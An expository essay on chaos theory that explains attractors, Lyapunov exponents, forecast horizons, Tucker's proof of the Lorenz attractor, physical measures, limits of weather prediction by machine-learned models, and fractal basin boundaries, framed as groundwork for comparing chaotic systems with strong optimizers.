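# Predictable Destinations and Unpredictable Paths: Chaotic Attractors and Strong Optimizers

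## States, attractors and the growth of small errors

A chaotic system, such as the weather, follows rules with no element of chance, but it cannot be forecast in detail far ahead because tiny differences in how it starts grow into large ones. Many chaotic systems also settle into a confined set of conditions, called an attractor. A forecaster who can no longer predict such a system's exact condition can still be sure that it lies somewhere in that set.

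A similar-sounding claim is made about strong optimizers, which are processes that select among options, or correct deviations, to bring about outcomes that rank high by some criterion. An amateur playing a chess grandmaster can foresee losing but not the grandmaster's moves. Whether the two claims are alike in more than wording depends on what is being forecast in each case and why the forecast succeeds or fails. Mathematicians have worked out both in some detail for chaos.

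### State space and attractors

The state of a system is the list of numbers that determines what it does next. A pendulum's state consists of two numbers, its angle and its speed. State space is the set of all states a system can be in, with each state a point, so a pendulum's state space is a surface with angle along one direction and speed along the other. As time passes, the point moves, and the sequence of states it passes through from a given start is a trajectory, or path.

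Friction brings the pendulum to rest, hanging straight down, after almost any push. This resting state is an attractor, a set of states that trajectories from a surrounding region approach and then stay near. Here the set has only one member. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system ends up on that attractor. A system may have several attractors. A marble on a surface with two hollows comes to rest at the bottom of one or the other, and the ridge between the hollows separates the two basins.

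The standard chaotic example comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who in 1963 cut the physics of a fluid layer, warm at the bottom and cool at the top, down to three equations:

dx/dt = σ(y − x),  dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y,  dz/dt = xy − βz

Here x measures how fast the fluid turns over (its sign gives the direction), y measures the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The three constants describe the fluid and the strength of the heating. Lorenz used σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, and most people who study the system still use these values.

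The equations have three steady states, where x, y and z stay constant. One is the origin, where the fluid does not move. In the other two, the fluid turns steadily in one direction or the other. They lie at x = y = ±√(β(ρ − 1)) and z = ρ − 1, which for the standard values means x = y = ±8.49 and z = 27. With weaker heating, the fluid can settle into one of these two. *Chaotic spin chains in AdS/CFT* (2022), a physics paper that uses the Lorenz system to check its numerical methods, puts the onset of chaos at ρ of about 24.74. The tutorial *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026) shows that at ρ = 28 all three steady states are unstable, so a trajectory that starts near one of them moves away. It then circles one of the two turning states in widening loops, crosses over, circles the other, and crosses back. The number of loops on each side varies without any evident pattern. In three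 dimensions, the trajectory traces a shape with two wings.

Almost every starting state leads to that figure, so it is an attractor, like the pendulum's resting point, but its shape is far more intricate. Each wing looks like a single surface but is a stack of infinitely many sheets, and magnifying any part of the stack reveals more sheets. This endless fine structure is called fractal, and mathematicians call an attractor that has it a strange attractor.

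There are three kinds of forecast for the same system. A path forecast predicts the state at a particular moment, for example that x will be −7.3 at time 50 or, less precisely, that the state will be on the left wing. A destination forecast predicts the set of states in which the system ends up, for example that at time 50 the state will be on the two-winged figure, with x somewhere between about −20 and 20. A frequency forecast predicts how often the system will be in each kind of state over a long time, for example that x will be below zero half the time. The same division applies to an optimizer, whose path is a series of actions and whose destination is a class of outcomes, such as a won game. For the Lorenz system, the path forecast fails early, at a time that can be roughly calculated.

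### How fast nearby paths separate

Start two copies of the Lorenz system a hair's breadth apart. Both stay on the attractor, but the gap between them grows, and as long as it is small it grows on average exponentially:

d(t) = δ·e^(λt)

where δ is the gap at the start and λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. In general a Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate (when it is positive) or approach each other (when it is negative). The exact definition takes (1/t)·ln(d(t)/δ), first lets the initial gap δ shrink to zero and then lets the time t run to infinity. A system with three variables has three exponents, one for each independent direction in which two states can differ. The largest one soon dominates, since almost any small difference has some component in the fastest-growing direction.

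A system whose trajectories stay bounded is usually considered chaotic if its largest Lyapunov exponent is positive. Some writers call an attractor "strange" only if its geometry is fractal, while Lucarini, Speranza and Vitolo, in *Physical and Mathematical Properties of a Quasi-Geostrophic Model of Intermediate Complexity*, use the word for any attractor with a positive largest exponent. The Lorenz attractor is strange under both definitions.

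Two copies of a system left alone soon drift as far apart as the attractor allows, and the gap between them then no longer shows how fast small errors grow. To measure λ, the programmer therefore keeps pulling the second copy back to a tiny distance from the first, records the factor by which the gap grew between pulls, and averages the logarithms of those factors. *Structural Distinction in ODE and PDE Chaos* (2026) obtained λ = 0.906 ± 0.001 for the Lorenz system in this way. *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (2025) held the gap at 10⁻⁸, averaged over 100,000 runs from random points on the attractor, and got 0.90642.

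The other two exponents explain how trajectories can separate and still converge on an attractor. One is zero and applies along the direction of motion, where a copy that starts a moment behind stays a moment behind. The other is about −14.57. All three add up to −(σ + 1 + β), or −13.67, so a small blob of starting states shrinks in volume by a factor of about 860,000 in every time unit, even as it stretches about two and a half times in one direction. The contraction flattens the blob onto the attractor, and the stretching pulls neighbouring states apart within it. Because the attractor is bounded, the stretched sheet has to fold over itself repeatedly, which produces the stack of sheets.

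The prediction horizon follows in two lines. A forecaster knows the starting state to within δ and can tolerate an error of up to Δ. The forecast becomes useless at the time T when the error has grown to the tolerance, δ·e^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ)·ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose λ = 0.906, the initial error is δ = 10⁻⁶ and the tolerance is Δ = 1, which is small against the 24 units between the centres of the two wings. The natural logarithm of Δ/δ is 13.8, so the forecast horizon T is 13.8/0.906, or about 15.2 time units. An instrument a thousand times more precise adds 6.9 to the logarithm, which extends the horizon by only 7.6 units, to about 22.9. Another thousandfold improvement adds the same 7.6. Chaotic paths are hard to forecast because multiplying the precision only adds a fixed amount to the horizon. A path forecast of the Lorenz system out to time 100 would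 need a starting state correct to about 40 decimal places, and no instrument is that precise.

Loosening the error tolerance extends the forecast no more than improving the measurement by the same factor does. Accepting an error of 10 instead of 1 adds 2.5 time units.

The formula's λ is an average over the whole attractor, but neighbouring trajectories separate much faster in some places than in others. Ziehmann-Schlumbohm, Fraedrich and Smith (1995), in *Ein internes Vorhersagbarkeitsexperiment im Lorenz-Modell*, studied how long small errors in the Lorenz system take to double and concluded that such an average need not be typical of the system. Some starting states allow longer forecasts than others, and identifying them is itself a forecasting task. The 15.2 units are therefore a planning figure, and a particular forecast may fail well before or well after that.

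### One binary digit per step

An even simpler system, the doubling map x → 2x mod 1, shows where the lost information goes. Each step doubles a number x between 0 and 1 and subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more.

The steps are easier to follow with x in binary, where the first digit after the point counts halves, the second quarters and the third eighths. Doubling moves every digit one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does in decimal, and the subtraction deletes any digit that has crossed the point. The binary number 0.1011 (0.6875 in decimal) becomes 0.011 (0.375), then 0.11 (0.75), then 0.1 (0.5). Each step removes the leading digit and puts the next digit of the starting value in its place.

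Suppose a forecaster has measured the starting value of x to 20 binary digits. After 20 steps all of those digits are gone, x depends entirely on the unmeasured digits from the 21st onward, and the forecaster knows only that x is between 0 and 1. The horizon formula gives the same result. An error doubles at every step, so λ = ln 2, and with δ = 2⁻²⁰ and Δ = 1 the formula gives T = 20. Measuring one more digit extends the forecast by exactly one step.

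In this picture, chaos creates no randomness, because the starting number already determines the later behaviour of x. The digits that determine it are too small to see at first, and the map brings them up to visible size one at a time.

### Measurement, model and computing power

"Unpredictable" can refer to three kinds of failure, which have different remedies. The horizon formula covers only the first, measurement error, in which the forecaster has the right rule and enough computing power but does not know the starting state exactly. Better instruments extend the horizon, but only logarithmically, as just shown.

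The second is model error, in which the rule itself is wrong. *Structural Distinction in ODE and PDE Chaos* happens to supply an example, since its simulations used 2.66 for β where most others use 8/3, or 2.6667. The difference looks negligible. But when z is near 27, the two versions of the third equation disagree by about 0.18 per time unit from the first instant, and chaos amplifies the disagreement like any other error. Two runs from an identical start, one with each value, will part company within a handful of time units, whereas a measurement error of 10⁻⁶ would have left about 15. No improvement in measurement repairs this. (The largest exponent, meanwhile, comes out at 0.906 with either value, so a model can be useless for the path while it gets a general property of the system right.)

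Third, a forecast can fail for lack of computing power, even when the forecaster knows both the rule and the starting point perfectly. If the doubling map starts at exactly √2 − 1, predicting x after n steps requires the binary digits of √2 from place n + 1 onward. A laptop can compute the millionth digit, but for n = 10³⁰ no computer could hold the digits that the calculation needs.

Limited precision also causes more ordinary errors in simulations of chaotic systems. A computer that runs the doubling map with 53 binary digits after the point reaches exactly zero within 53 steps from any starting value and stays there, although almost no true trajectory does so. In the Lorenz system, each rounding introduces a new small error that then grows, so a program must carry about 0.4 more decimal digits for each additional time unit of the forecast.

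These distinctions matter for the comparison with optimizers because the failures occur in different combinations. In chess both players see the whole board and know the rules, so only the third failure remains. In weather forecasting all three occur, and meteorologists have spent decades trying to tell them apart.

### How far ahead forecasters can see the weather

Meteorologists usually score a forecast by its anomaly correlation, which measures how well the forecast's departures from the seasonal average match, place by place, the departures that actually occurred. A score of 1 is perfect, and by convention a forecast needs at least 0.6 to be useful in practice. Lucarini and colleagues give 10 to 15 days as the horizon for forecasting the atmosphere's particular state. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, recount that Charney and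 colleagues found in 1966 that errors in an early model of the global atmosphere doubled every five days, and that others extrapolated the familiar two-week limit from this result. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

Better instruments could always extend a horizon of this sort a little. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that certain fluids with motion on many scales, though formally deterministic, are observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic ones. In such fluids, reducing the initial error without eliminating it could not extend the horizon beyond a finite limit. This is because errors would double faster in small eddies, which turn over faster than large ones, and then spread into the larger eddies.

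A rough sum shows how this produces a ceiling. Suppose an error takes a time τ to spread to the largest eddies from eddies half their size. In turbulence with a 5/3 energy spectrum, which is common, each step takes about 0.63 times as long when the eddies are half as large. An error that begins in very small eddies then needs a total of τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) to reach the largest, and this sum never exceeds about 2.7τ, however many terms it has. Better observations confine the initial error to smaller eddies, but each halving of their size adds less time than the one before. The 1963 system has only three equations and no hierarchy of eddies, so it has no such ceiling, and T grows slowly but without limit as δ shrinks.

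Meteorologists widely accept the idea of a ceiling on predictability but have more doubts about the 1969 calculation behind it. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that the model rests on an equation for two-dimensional flow, while its main results assume the 5/3 spectrum. The spectrum matters because the ceiling disappears if energy falls off steeply enough with decreasing size. Small eddies then no longer evolve faster than large ones, and the terms of the series stop shrinking.

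Later estimates with more realistic physics, which Vonich and Hakim summarise, put the limit somewhat beyond two weeks. In one, cutting today's initial errors to a tenth would extend skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In simulations fine enough to represent storm clouds, where the same model produces both the forecast and the "real" atmosphere, errors level off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Ensemble forecasts, which average many runs from slightly different starts, keep some skill to about 23 days.

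Machine-learned weather models have since reopened the question. Each is a neural network trained on about forty years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of the past global atmosphere from observations and a physics-based model. The network takes the present state of the atmosphere and predicts its state some hours later, and forecasters feed each prediction back in to forecast further ahead. The network runs fast, and researchers can compute exactly how each number in the starting state affects the final error.

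Vonich and Hakim used that second feature on GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind. For 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, they repeatedly made small changes to the starting state and reran the forecast to bring it closer to what later happened. Error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. The changes were about as large as the usual uncertainty in such starting states. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic limited the fit to 14 days, since longer fits need ever finer adjustments. With 64-bit arithmetic, on 61 of the cases, the fit reached 32 days, and the forecasts stayed practically useful for 27.5 days and detectably better than the untuned ones for 33.

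This is an existence proof, and the method requires knowledge of the future it forecasts. If sound, it would show that some starting states close to the measured one lead to good forecasts a month ahead, although Lorenz's argument implies that no such state should exist. Vonich and Hakim suggested that rapid error growth at small scales may affect the large scales only weakly.

One reason for doubt is that machine-learned models lack the rapid growth of small-scale errors. Vonich and Hakim found that errors in GraphCast's large-scale pattern grew exponentially, as in any chaotic system, doubling about once a day, but without the initial burst seen in physics-based models. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, looked for the burst in four newer models designed to produce ensembles, and reported that these models reproduce it poorly. Their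 evidence is limited because it comes from a single starting date, and at scales of about 400 km three of the four models began with their spread already at its natural maximum, so it could not grow further. The fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, began with a spread more than ten times too small, and its spread remained too small.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a cause and test it. They trained 12 networks of identical design on records, of varying completeness, from a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than networks trained on the full record. Their errors also grew at a steady rate however small the initial error, as in the 1963 Lorenz system. In networks trained on the full record,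 small errors grew explosively, as they do in the true system. The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, a Huawei model with versions for different time steps. The 24-hour version stayed useful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for 2.0 days, but small errors in the 1-hour version grew in a way much closer to what physics predicts.

So coarse records give the network a smoother atmosphere to learn, which makes large-scale patterns easier to forecast but makes the network's behaviour weaker evidence about the limits of predicting the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution, however, that a network is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a physics-based model. Vonich and Hakim could reply that they checked their forecasts against the reanalysis of the real weather, not against another run of GraphCast.

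The more serious doubt is about the tuning. When Vonich and Hakim fed their tuned starting states to Pangu-Weather, errors fell by at most 21%, at day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same range. So part of what the tuning had corrected was GraphCast's own error. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) tested this directly with ten-day forecasts from 36 starting dates. Tuning only the starting state cut GraphCast's forecast error by 79%, tuning only a small correction to the network's weights cut it by 76%, and tuning both together cut it by 80%. Measurement error and model error were therefore interchangeable in the fit, although they are easy to separate in theory.

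They then used Pangu-Weather as a check, accepting a change to the starting state only when it improved both models' forecasts. The gap between the two models' gains from the same starting state shrank from 64 percentage points to 10, which suggests that the remaining changes were closer to real corrections of the measured atmosphere. But this check would not detect errors that both models share. When the two researchers allowed GraphCast a separate weight correction for each day, the error fell by 87%, but it is then hard to say whether the procedure is correcting the model or memorising one particular stretch of weather. They had read the 30-day result as evidence of a longer intrinsic limit, and they now regard that reading as uncertain. Even if it is correct, nobody has yet found a way to identify the right starting state before the month is over.

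## Why the attractor stays predictable when the path does not

In the Lorenz system, small errors grow only along the sheets of the attractor. An error across the sheets shrinks by a factor of about two million in each time unit. A forecaster who misjudges the starting state therefore soon cannot tell where on the attractor the system is, but can be increasingly sure that it is on the attractor. Mathematicians can prove this without following any single path for long.

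### Stretching, squeezing and folding

The rate at which volume changes in the Lorenz system is the sum of three terms, each measuring how a variable's rate of change depends on that variable itself. The terms are −σ for x, −1 for y and −β for z, and they add up to the −13.67 of the previous section. This sum does not depend on x, y or z, so a blob of starting states shrinks by the same factor of 860,000 per time unit wherever it starts. Over ten time units the factor is about 10⁵⁹, and the set that the trajectories approach has zero volume.

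After one time unit, a cube of starting states 0.01 on each side becomes, on average, a sliver about 0.025 long, 0.01 wide and 0.000000005 thick.

The logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), is a clear example of stretching and folding. With r = 4, it stretches each half of the interval from 0 to 1 to cover the whole interval and folds the right half back over the left, so that x and 1 − x land on the same point.

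The Lorenz flow cuts sets of states as well as folding them. A trajectory descending towards the origin turns to one wing or the other, depending on which side of a certain surface it lies. States exactly on the surface flow into the origin and never come out. Tucker (2002), in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, compares the effect to a razor blade's. The surface cuts a stretched strip of states in two, the pieces travel round opposite wings, and the flow lays one above the other.

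### Regions that no path can leave

A trapping region is a set of states that the system's rule sends into itself, so a trajectory that enters it never leaves. To prove that a region is trapping, one checks a single step from every state in it, which is often far easier than following one state for many steps.

The logistic map with r = 3.8 sends each state x to 3.8x(1 − x). The product x(1 − x) is at most 1/4, so no step can produce a value above 3.8/4 = 0.95. The graph of the rule is a single hump, so its lowest value on any interval is at one of the ends. On the interval from 0.1805 to 0.95, the lower end goes to about 0.562 and the upper end goes to 3.8 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.1805. Every state that starts in the interval therefore stays in it.

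Trajectories that start outside the interval from 0.1805 to 0.95 soon enter it. Below 0.1805, each step multiplies x by at least 3.1, so x climbs until it is inside. Above 0.95, x drops below 0.1805 in one step and then climbs. Even from a start of one millionth, x enters the interval in ten steps, and only starts at exactly 0 and 1 never do. So a forecaster who knows only that the start is not extremely close to 0 or 1 can guarantee that x will lie between 0.1805 and 0.95 at step one million.

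The guarantee holds whether or not the map is chaotic at r = 3.8, which is much harder to establish. Computer runs look chaotic, but an orbit that looks irregular for a billion steps could still settle into a long repeating cycle, which would also lie between 0.1805 and 0.95. Wilkinson (2008), in *Smooth Ergodic Theory*, explains that the conditions that guarantee chaotic statistics in this family of maps involve infinitely many steps, so nobody can verify them directly for a given r, though other methods work for a few special values, such as r = 4.

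A similar calculation works for the Lorenz system. Let D be the distance of the state from the point (0, 0, 38), where 38 is σ + ρ. Differentiating D² and substituting the three equations makes every product of different variables cancel, which leaves

½·d(D²)/dt = 963 − 10x² − y² − (8/3)(z − 19)²

The right-hand side is positive only inside an ellipsoid centered at (0, 0, 19), and no point of that ellipsoid is more than 39.3 from (0, 0, 38). Beyond that distance, D always decreases. The ball of radius 40 centered at (0, 0, 38) is therefore a trapping region, and every trajectory enters it.

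The ball and the constant loss of volume together imply that trajectories end up in a bounded set of zero volume, but little else. All three steady states are in the ball, and the same calculation works with weaker heating, when the fluid can settle into steady turning. A long repeating loop would also be consistent with the result, and on a computer screen it could look just like the two-winged figure.

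### The computer-assisted proof

For more than thirty years, mathematicians did not know whether the Lorenz equations really have a strange attractor. In the meantime they built a geometric model, an idealised flow defined to have the properties that simulations of the Lorenz system suggested, and they understood it well. In 1998 Stephen Smale's list of problems for the next century included whether the actual equations behave like the model, and Tucker soon showed that they do.

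Tucker's proof that the Lorenz attractor exists records only where trajectories cross the plane z = 27 on their way down. After each crossing, a trajectory goes round a wing and comes back to the plane. The return map takes each crossing point to the next, which reduces a flow in three dimensions to a map in two. Tucker laid out two mirror-image strips of small rectangles on the plane. For each rectangle, a program computed an area certain to contain the landing places of all its points. To guarantee this, the program used interval arithmetic, storing every number as a lower bound rounded down and an upper bound rounded up. If a rectangle grew too large on the way, the program split it and followed the pieces separately. All the landing areas fell inside the strips, so the strips are a trapping region for the return map.

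A trip usually takes less than one time unit, far less than the prediction horizon for any reasonably accurate measurement. So the program made many forecasts, all of them short, each for a whole patch of states. These are enough for all time because every trip ends where another computed trip begins.

Trajectories that pass close to the origin needed separate treatment because the flow slows down there. A trajectory on the cutting surface never gets past the origin, so a program following it step by step would never finish. The program therefore stops following a trajectory when it reaches a small cube around the origin. Inside the cube, a change of coordinates makes the flow almost linear, and Tucker derived formulas that bound where and in what direction trajectories leave.

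To prove chaos, he gave each rectangle a narrow cone of directions. The program checked that the return map sends every cone inside the cone at its landing place, and that it eventually lengthens the arrows in it. In large parts of the strips, a single trip shrinks distances in every direction, but earlier trips have stretched them by more than enough to compensate. A stretching segment also grows fast enough that the razor blade cannot chop it into ever smaller pieces. Each piece more than doubles in length before the blade cuts it again, so the longer part left by the new cut is longer than the piece was after the previous one. Eventually one piece reaches across the attractor. A tiny blob of starting states therefore spreads over the whole attractor, so the attractor cannot be a repeating loop and the path cannot be forecast far ahead.

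At the standard values of σ, ρ and β, the Lorenz equations provably have a strange attractor. The attractor persists under small changes to these values and has a single set of long-run frequencies.

Bugs in a program can invalidate a proof that relies on it, and Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, reports that Tucker found and fixed some in his own. Immler repeated the calculation in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is software that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. The calculation covered 400 rectangles, took about 132 hours of processor time, and confirmed the trapping region and the cones. The proof still depends on the original paper for the analysis near the origin, whose bounds Immler assumed, and for the final steps from the numerical bounds to the existence of the attractor.

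### Time averages and the physical measure

Knowing the attractor leaves open how often the system visits each part of it. Pick any quantity h that varies continuously with the state, such as z itself. Its time average over a long period T is the total of h along the trajectory, divided by T. A physical measure is a distribution μ over states for which

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ h(state at time t) dt → ∫ h dμ as T grows

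for every such h and for almost every starting state in some region of positive volume. The left side is an average along one path, while the right side is an average over the attractor and mentions no path. The share of time spent in a given part of the attractor is the special case in which h is close to 1 there and close to 0 elsewhere.

The requirement about volume is essential. Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, from the 1930s, already guarantees that time averages settle for almost every start, but "almost every" is relative to a chosen invariant distribution, meaning one that the system's rule leaves unchanged. Chazottes (2012), in *Fluctuations of observables in dynamical systems*, points out that a chaotic system typically has uncountably many of these. For example, each unstable repeating loop has one that puts all its weight on the loop. The Lorenz attractor has zero volume, so an invariant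 distribution on it need not describe any trajectory that starts off the attractor, as nearly all do.

Trajectories that start outside the attractor end up with its frequencies because of the contraction. If two trajectories converge, the difference between their values of h goes to zero, so their long-run averages of h are equal. Wilkinson traces this observation to Eberhard Hopf, who used it in the 1930s. Each crossing point on the plane z = 27 lies on a curve of points whose trajectories converge with one another, so one can treat the whole curve as a single point. This turns the return map into a map of an interval, which stretches distances and has one break, at the cut. Such maps have a unique smooth density of visits, because repeated stretching spreads out any small clump of points.

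The density on the line then gives frequencies on the plane, and weighting each crossing by the time until the next one gives frequencies for the flow. *Statistical Stability of Geometric Lorenz Attractors* (Alves and Soufi, 2012) sets out this construction and shows that the average trip time is finite, even though trips that pass near the origin can take arbitrarily long. The average stays finite because the delay grows only logarithmically as the trajectory passes closer to the cutting surface. Passing a million times closer adds about 1.2 time units.

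No simulation is needed to show that a typical Lorenz trajectory has x below zero exactly half the time. Reversing the signs of x and y leaves the Lorenz equations unchanged, so it must turn the attractor's physical measure into a physical measure for the same attractor. The attractor has only one such measure, so that measure is symmetric and gives equal weight to x below zero and x above zero.

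"Typical" excludes a set of starting points whose total volume is zero. In the Lorenz system, this set contains the steady states, the repeating loops and everything that flows into them. A point with x = y = 0, for example, moves straight along the z-axis to the origin. In the doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, the excluded points include every fraction. The orbit of 1/3 alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, while a typical orbit spreads evenly over the interval. A starting point drawn at random avoids the excluded set with probability 1, but one chosen another way may not. Every number a computer can store is a fraction, so the simulated doubling map in the previous section started in the excluded set and collapsed to zero.

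In the 1960s and 1970s, Sinai, Ruelle and Bowen showed that a physical measure exists for attractors that stretch and contract at uniform rates everywhere. SRB measures are named after them. The Lorenz attractor falls outside that class because it contains a steady state, the origin. A later theorem covers all attractors of the Lorenz type and shows that the exceptions in the basin have zero volume. *Singular Hyperbolic Attractors Are Statistical Stable* (Fanaee and Soufi, 2020) builds on that theorem.

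The results are weaker where the stretching fails at some points, such as the top of the logistic map's hump. Michael Jakobson proved that the logistic map has a smooth density of visits for a set of r values near 4 that has positive total length. But Wilkinson notes that almost every orbit ends in a repeating cycle for an open and dense set of r values, so some of these values lie arbitrarily close to any chaotic one. Wang and Young proved results like Jakobson's in *Analysis of a Class of Strange Attractors*, again only for some parameter values. Their results cover a family that includes the attractors of the Hénon map, a two-variable relative of the logistic map. No comparable theorem exists for a realistic model of the atmosphere.

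### Frequencies without a destination

The logistic map has an exact solution at r = 4. If x = sin²(πu), with u between 0 and 1, then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²(πu) cos²(πu) = sin²(2πu). Each step therefore doubles u, so the map is the doubling map in another coordinate.

Errors therefore double on average at each step, as they do in the doubling map. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to about the size of the whole interval after log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 33 steps. Forecasting the destination does not help here, because the attractor is the whole interval from 0 to 1, and the forecaster already knew that x was in it.

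The frequencies, by contrast, are known exactly. A typical orbit of the doubling map spreads u evenly over the interval, and x is below a given value a when u is within arcsin(√a)/π of either end, so x spends a share (2/π)·arcsin(√a) of its time below a. For a = 0.1 this is 20.5%, and by symmetry x spends another 20.5% of its time above 0.9. It spends only 6.4% of its time in the equally wide band between 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who knows the start only to within 10⁻¹⁰ and has to bet on x at step 1,000 can do no better than to use these percentages as odds.

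At r = 3.8, a few lines of arithmetic were enough to forecast the destination and rule out nearly a quarter of the interval. There is no such formula for the frequencies, so being able to make one kind of forecast does not guarantee being able to make the other.

### How fast the averages settle

Birkhoff's theorem gives no rate of convergence. Chazottes notes that convergence can be arbitrarily slow, and that an observer cannot know in practice whether the observed orbit is typical. Stronger guarantees require a system whose correlation with its starting state fades quickly. The values of h at widely separated times are then nearly independent, and their average behaves much like the average of many coin tosses. Its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of steps, and the chance of a large error falls exponentially with n. If correlations fade too slowly, that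 chance may fall only as a power of n, and the errors may not follow a bell curve.

For the logistic map at r = 4, adding up the correlations between successive visits gives a typical error of about 0.52/√n in the measured share of time below 0.1. This error is about 5 percentage points after 100 steps, half a point after 10,000, and a twentieth of a point after a million, so each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many steps. In a path forecast, by contrast, each further decimal place in the starting value adds only about 3.3 steps.

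Wang and Young proved exponential loss of memory and bell-shaped fluctuations for their family of attractors. That family does not include the Lorenz flow, and Chazottes considers only maps, so neither gives a rate for that flow.

### Small changes to the rule

Two versions of the Lorenz system with slightly different values of β soon follow very different paths, as the previous section showed. If their frequencies differed as much, frequency forecasts would be useless, because nobody knows a real system's rule exactly.

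Statistical stability prevents this. A family of systems is statistically stable if the physical measure varies continuously with the rule, so that a small enough change in the rule changes the long-run average of any continuous quantity by as little as one likes. Alves and Soufi proved this for flows close to the geometric Lorenz model, and Fanaee and Soufi extended it to every attractor of the Lorenz type. Their proofs use the same reduction to a map of an interval. A small change to the flow changes the interval map only slightly, and the map still stretches at no less than some fixed minimum rate. The density of visits then changes only slightly, and so do the frequencies of the flow.

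The theorems have two practical limits. They establish that the frequencies change continuously with the rule, but not how far they move when, say, β changes by 0.007. They also apply only if the changed rule is smooth and close to the original in its slopes and curvatures as well as its values. Computer rounding errors do not meet this condition, and in the doubling map they destroy the correct frequencies completely. Simulations of the Lorenz system still draw the same picture from any start and at any reasonable precision, which is strong evidence that rounding does little harm there, but statistical stability does not prove it. Some other systems are not statistically stable, and their frequencies can jump when the rule changes slightly.

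### Weather and climate

Weather is the path the atmosphere takes, and climate is how often it is in each state. We can't forecast whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but we can forecast that the month will be warmer than January. One score meteorologists use, the anomaly correlation, gives no credit to a forecast that only repeats the seasonal average. A weather forecast has reached its horizon when it is no better than a forecast based on climate alone.

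The trapping ball also has a physical counterpart. A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, roughly as the fourth power of its temperature, so an Earth much hotter than its balance point cools, and a much colder one warms. This keeps temperatures within limits, whatever the winds do.

Climate averages also settle slowly. If the mean July temperature at some place varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and the years are nearly independent, then averaging over 30 years, the period meteorologists conventionally use to define a climate, gives the long-run July mean only to within about 0.3 °C.

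The comparison between the climate and the Lorenz system is weakest for projecting the effect of more carbon dioxide, which is where climate forecasting is most useful. Carbon dioxide changes the rule the atmosphere follows, so the projection must estimate how the long-run frequencies of different kinds of weather respond. A climate model that cannot predict the weather on a particular day in 2060 can still get that response roughly right, much as the Lorenz system with a slightly wrong β still spends half its time on each wing. But the theorems behind the Lorenz example apply to small, permanent changes in systems of the Lorenz type. The atmosphere is not known to be one, and the amount of carbon dioxide keeps changing while the averages are still settling. Climatologists have no theorem that guarantees a small response, so they rely on the balance of energy, records of past climates and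 agreement between models.

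## When the destination cannot be predicted either

The Lorenz system is a favourable case because almost every starting point leads to the same attractor, the attractor lasts forever, and small errors in the rule barely change how often the system visits each part of it. In systems that don't meet all of these conditions, forecasts of the destination or of these frequencies fail.

### Fractal basin boundaries

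*Multistability and unpredictability* (Daza, Wagemakers and Sanjuán, 2024) uses a decision-making toy to introduce systems with several attractors. The toy is a magnet on a swinging rod, hung above three fixed magnets labelled yes, no and maybe. Friction guarantees that the rod will stop over one of the three. If it starts close to a magnet it will probably stop there, but from further out a tiny difference in the release point can change which magnet it stops over.

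How hard the answer is to forecast depends on the boundary between the basins. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) introduced a measure of this, now called the uncertainty exponent and written α. Suppose a forecaster knows the starting state only to within ε, and let f(ε) be the share of starting states for which an error of that size could change the destination. For small ε,

f(ε) ≈ C·ε^α

where C is a constant. If the boundary is a smooth curve, the uncertain states form a strip along it whose width is proportional to ε. Then α = 1, and a tenfold better measurement cuts the uncertain share tenfold. A fractal boundary has new detail at every magnification, so a finer measurement resolves some of the boundary and runs into more of it, and α is below 1. With α = 0.2, a tenfold better measurement cuts the uncertain share by a factor of only 10^0.2, or 1.58. Halving the share takes 2⁵ =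 32 times the precision.

In *The End of Classical Determinism*, Sommerer describes a particle that slides with friction in a landscape with two valleys. Without any other push, the particle settles at the bottom of one valley, and the boundary between the basins is smooth. Sommerer then adds a regular side-to-side push. A particle that reaches the top of the ridge with almost no speed now tips one way or the other depending on the timing of the push, and it may cross the ridge again before friction traps it. The boundary becomes fractal, with α = 0.85. The particle also no longer comes to rest, because each valley now holds a strange attractor.

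Once the particle has settled in the right-hand valley, it stays there forever, but nobody can predict its position in the valley after about 50 swings, even from a start known to eight decimal places. The destination is uncertain only for starts near the boundary, and Sommerer's map of the basins has large areas where it is certain.

McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) argued that fractal boundaries should be common in typical systems, and some boundaries have much lower exponents than Sommerer's. In a model of two coupled nerve cells, *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) found that cutting the uncertain share tenfold requires reducing the starting error by a factor of 10^5.6, or about 400,000. When a system has three or more attractors, it can also have a boundary where every point touches all the basins. Mathematicians call these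 Wada basins, and even a damped pendulum with a regular push can have them. Near such a boundary, a small starting error leaves every outcome possible.

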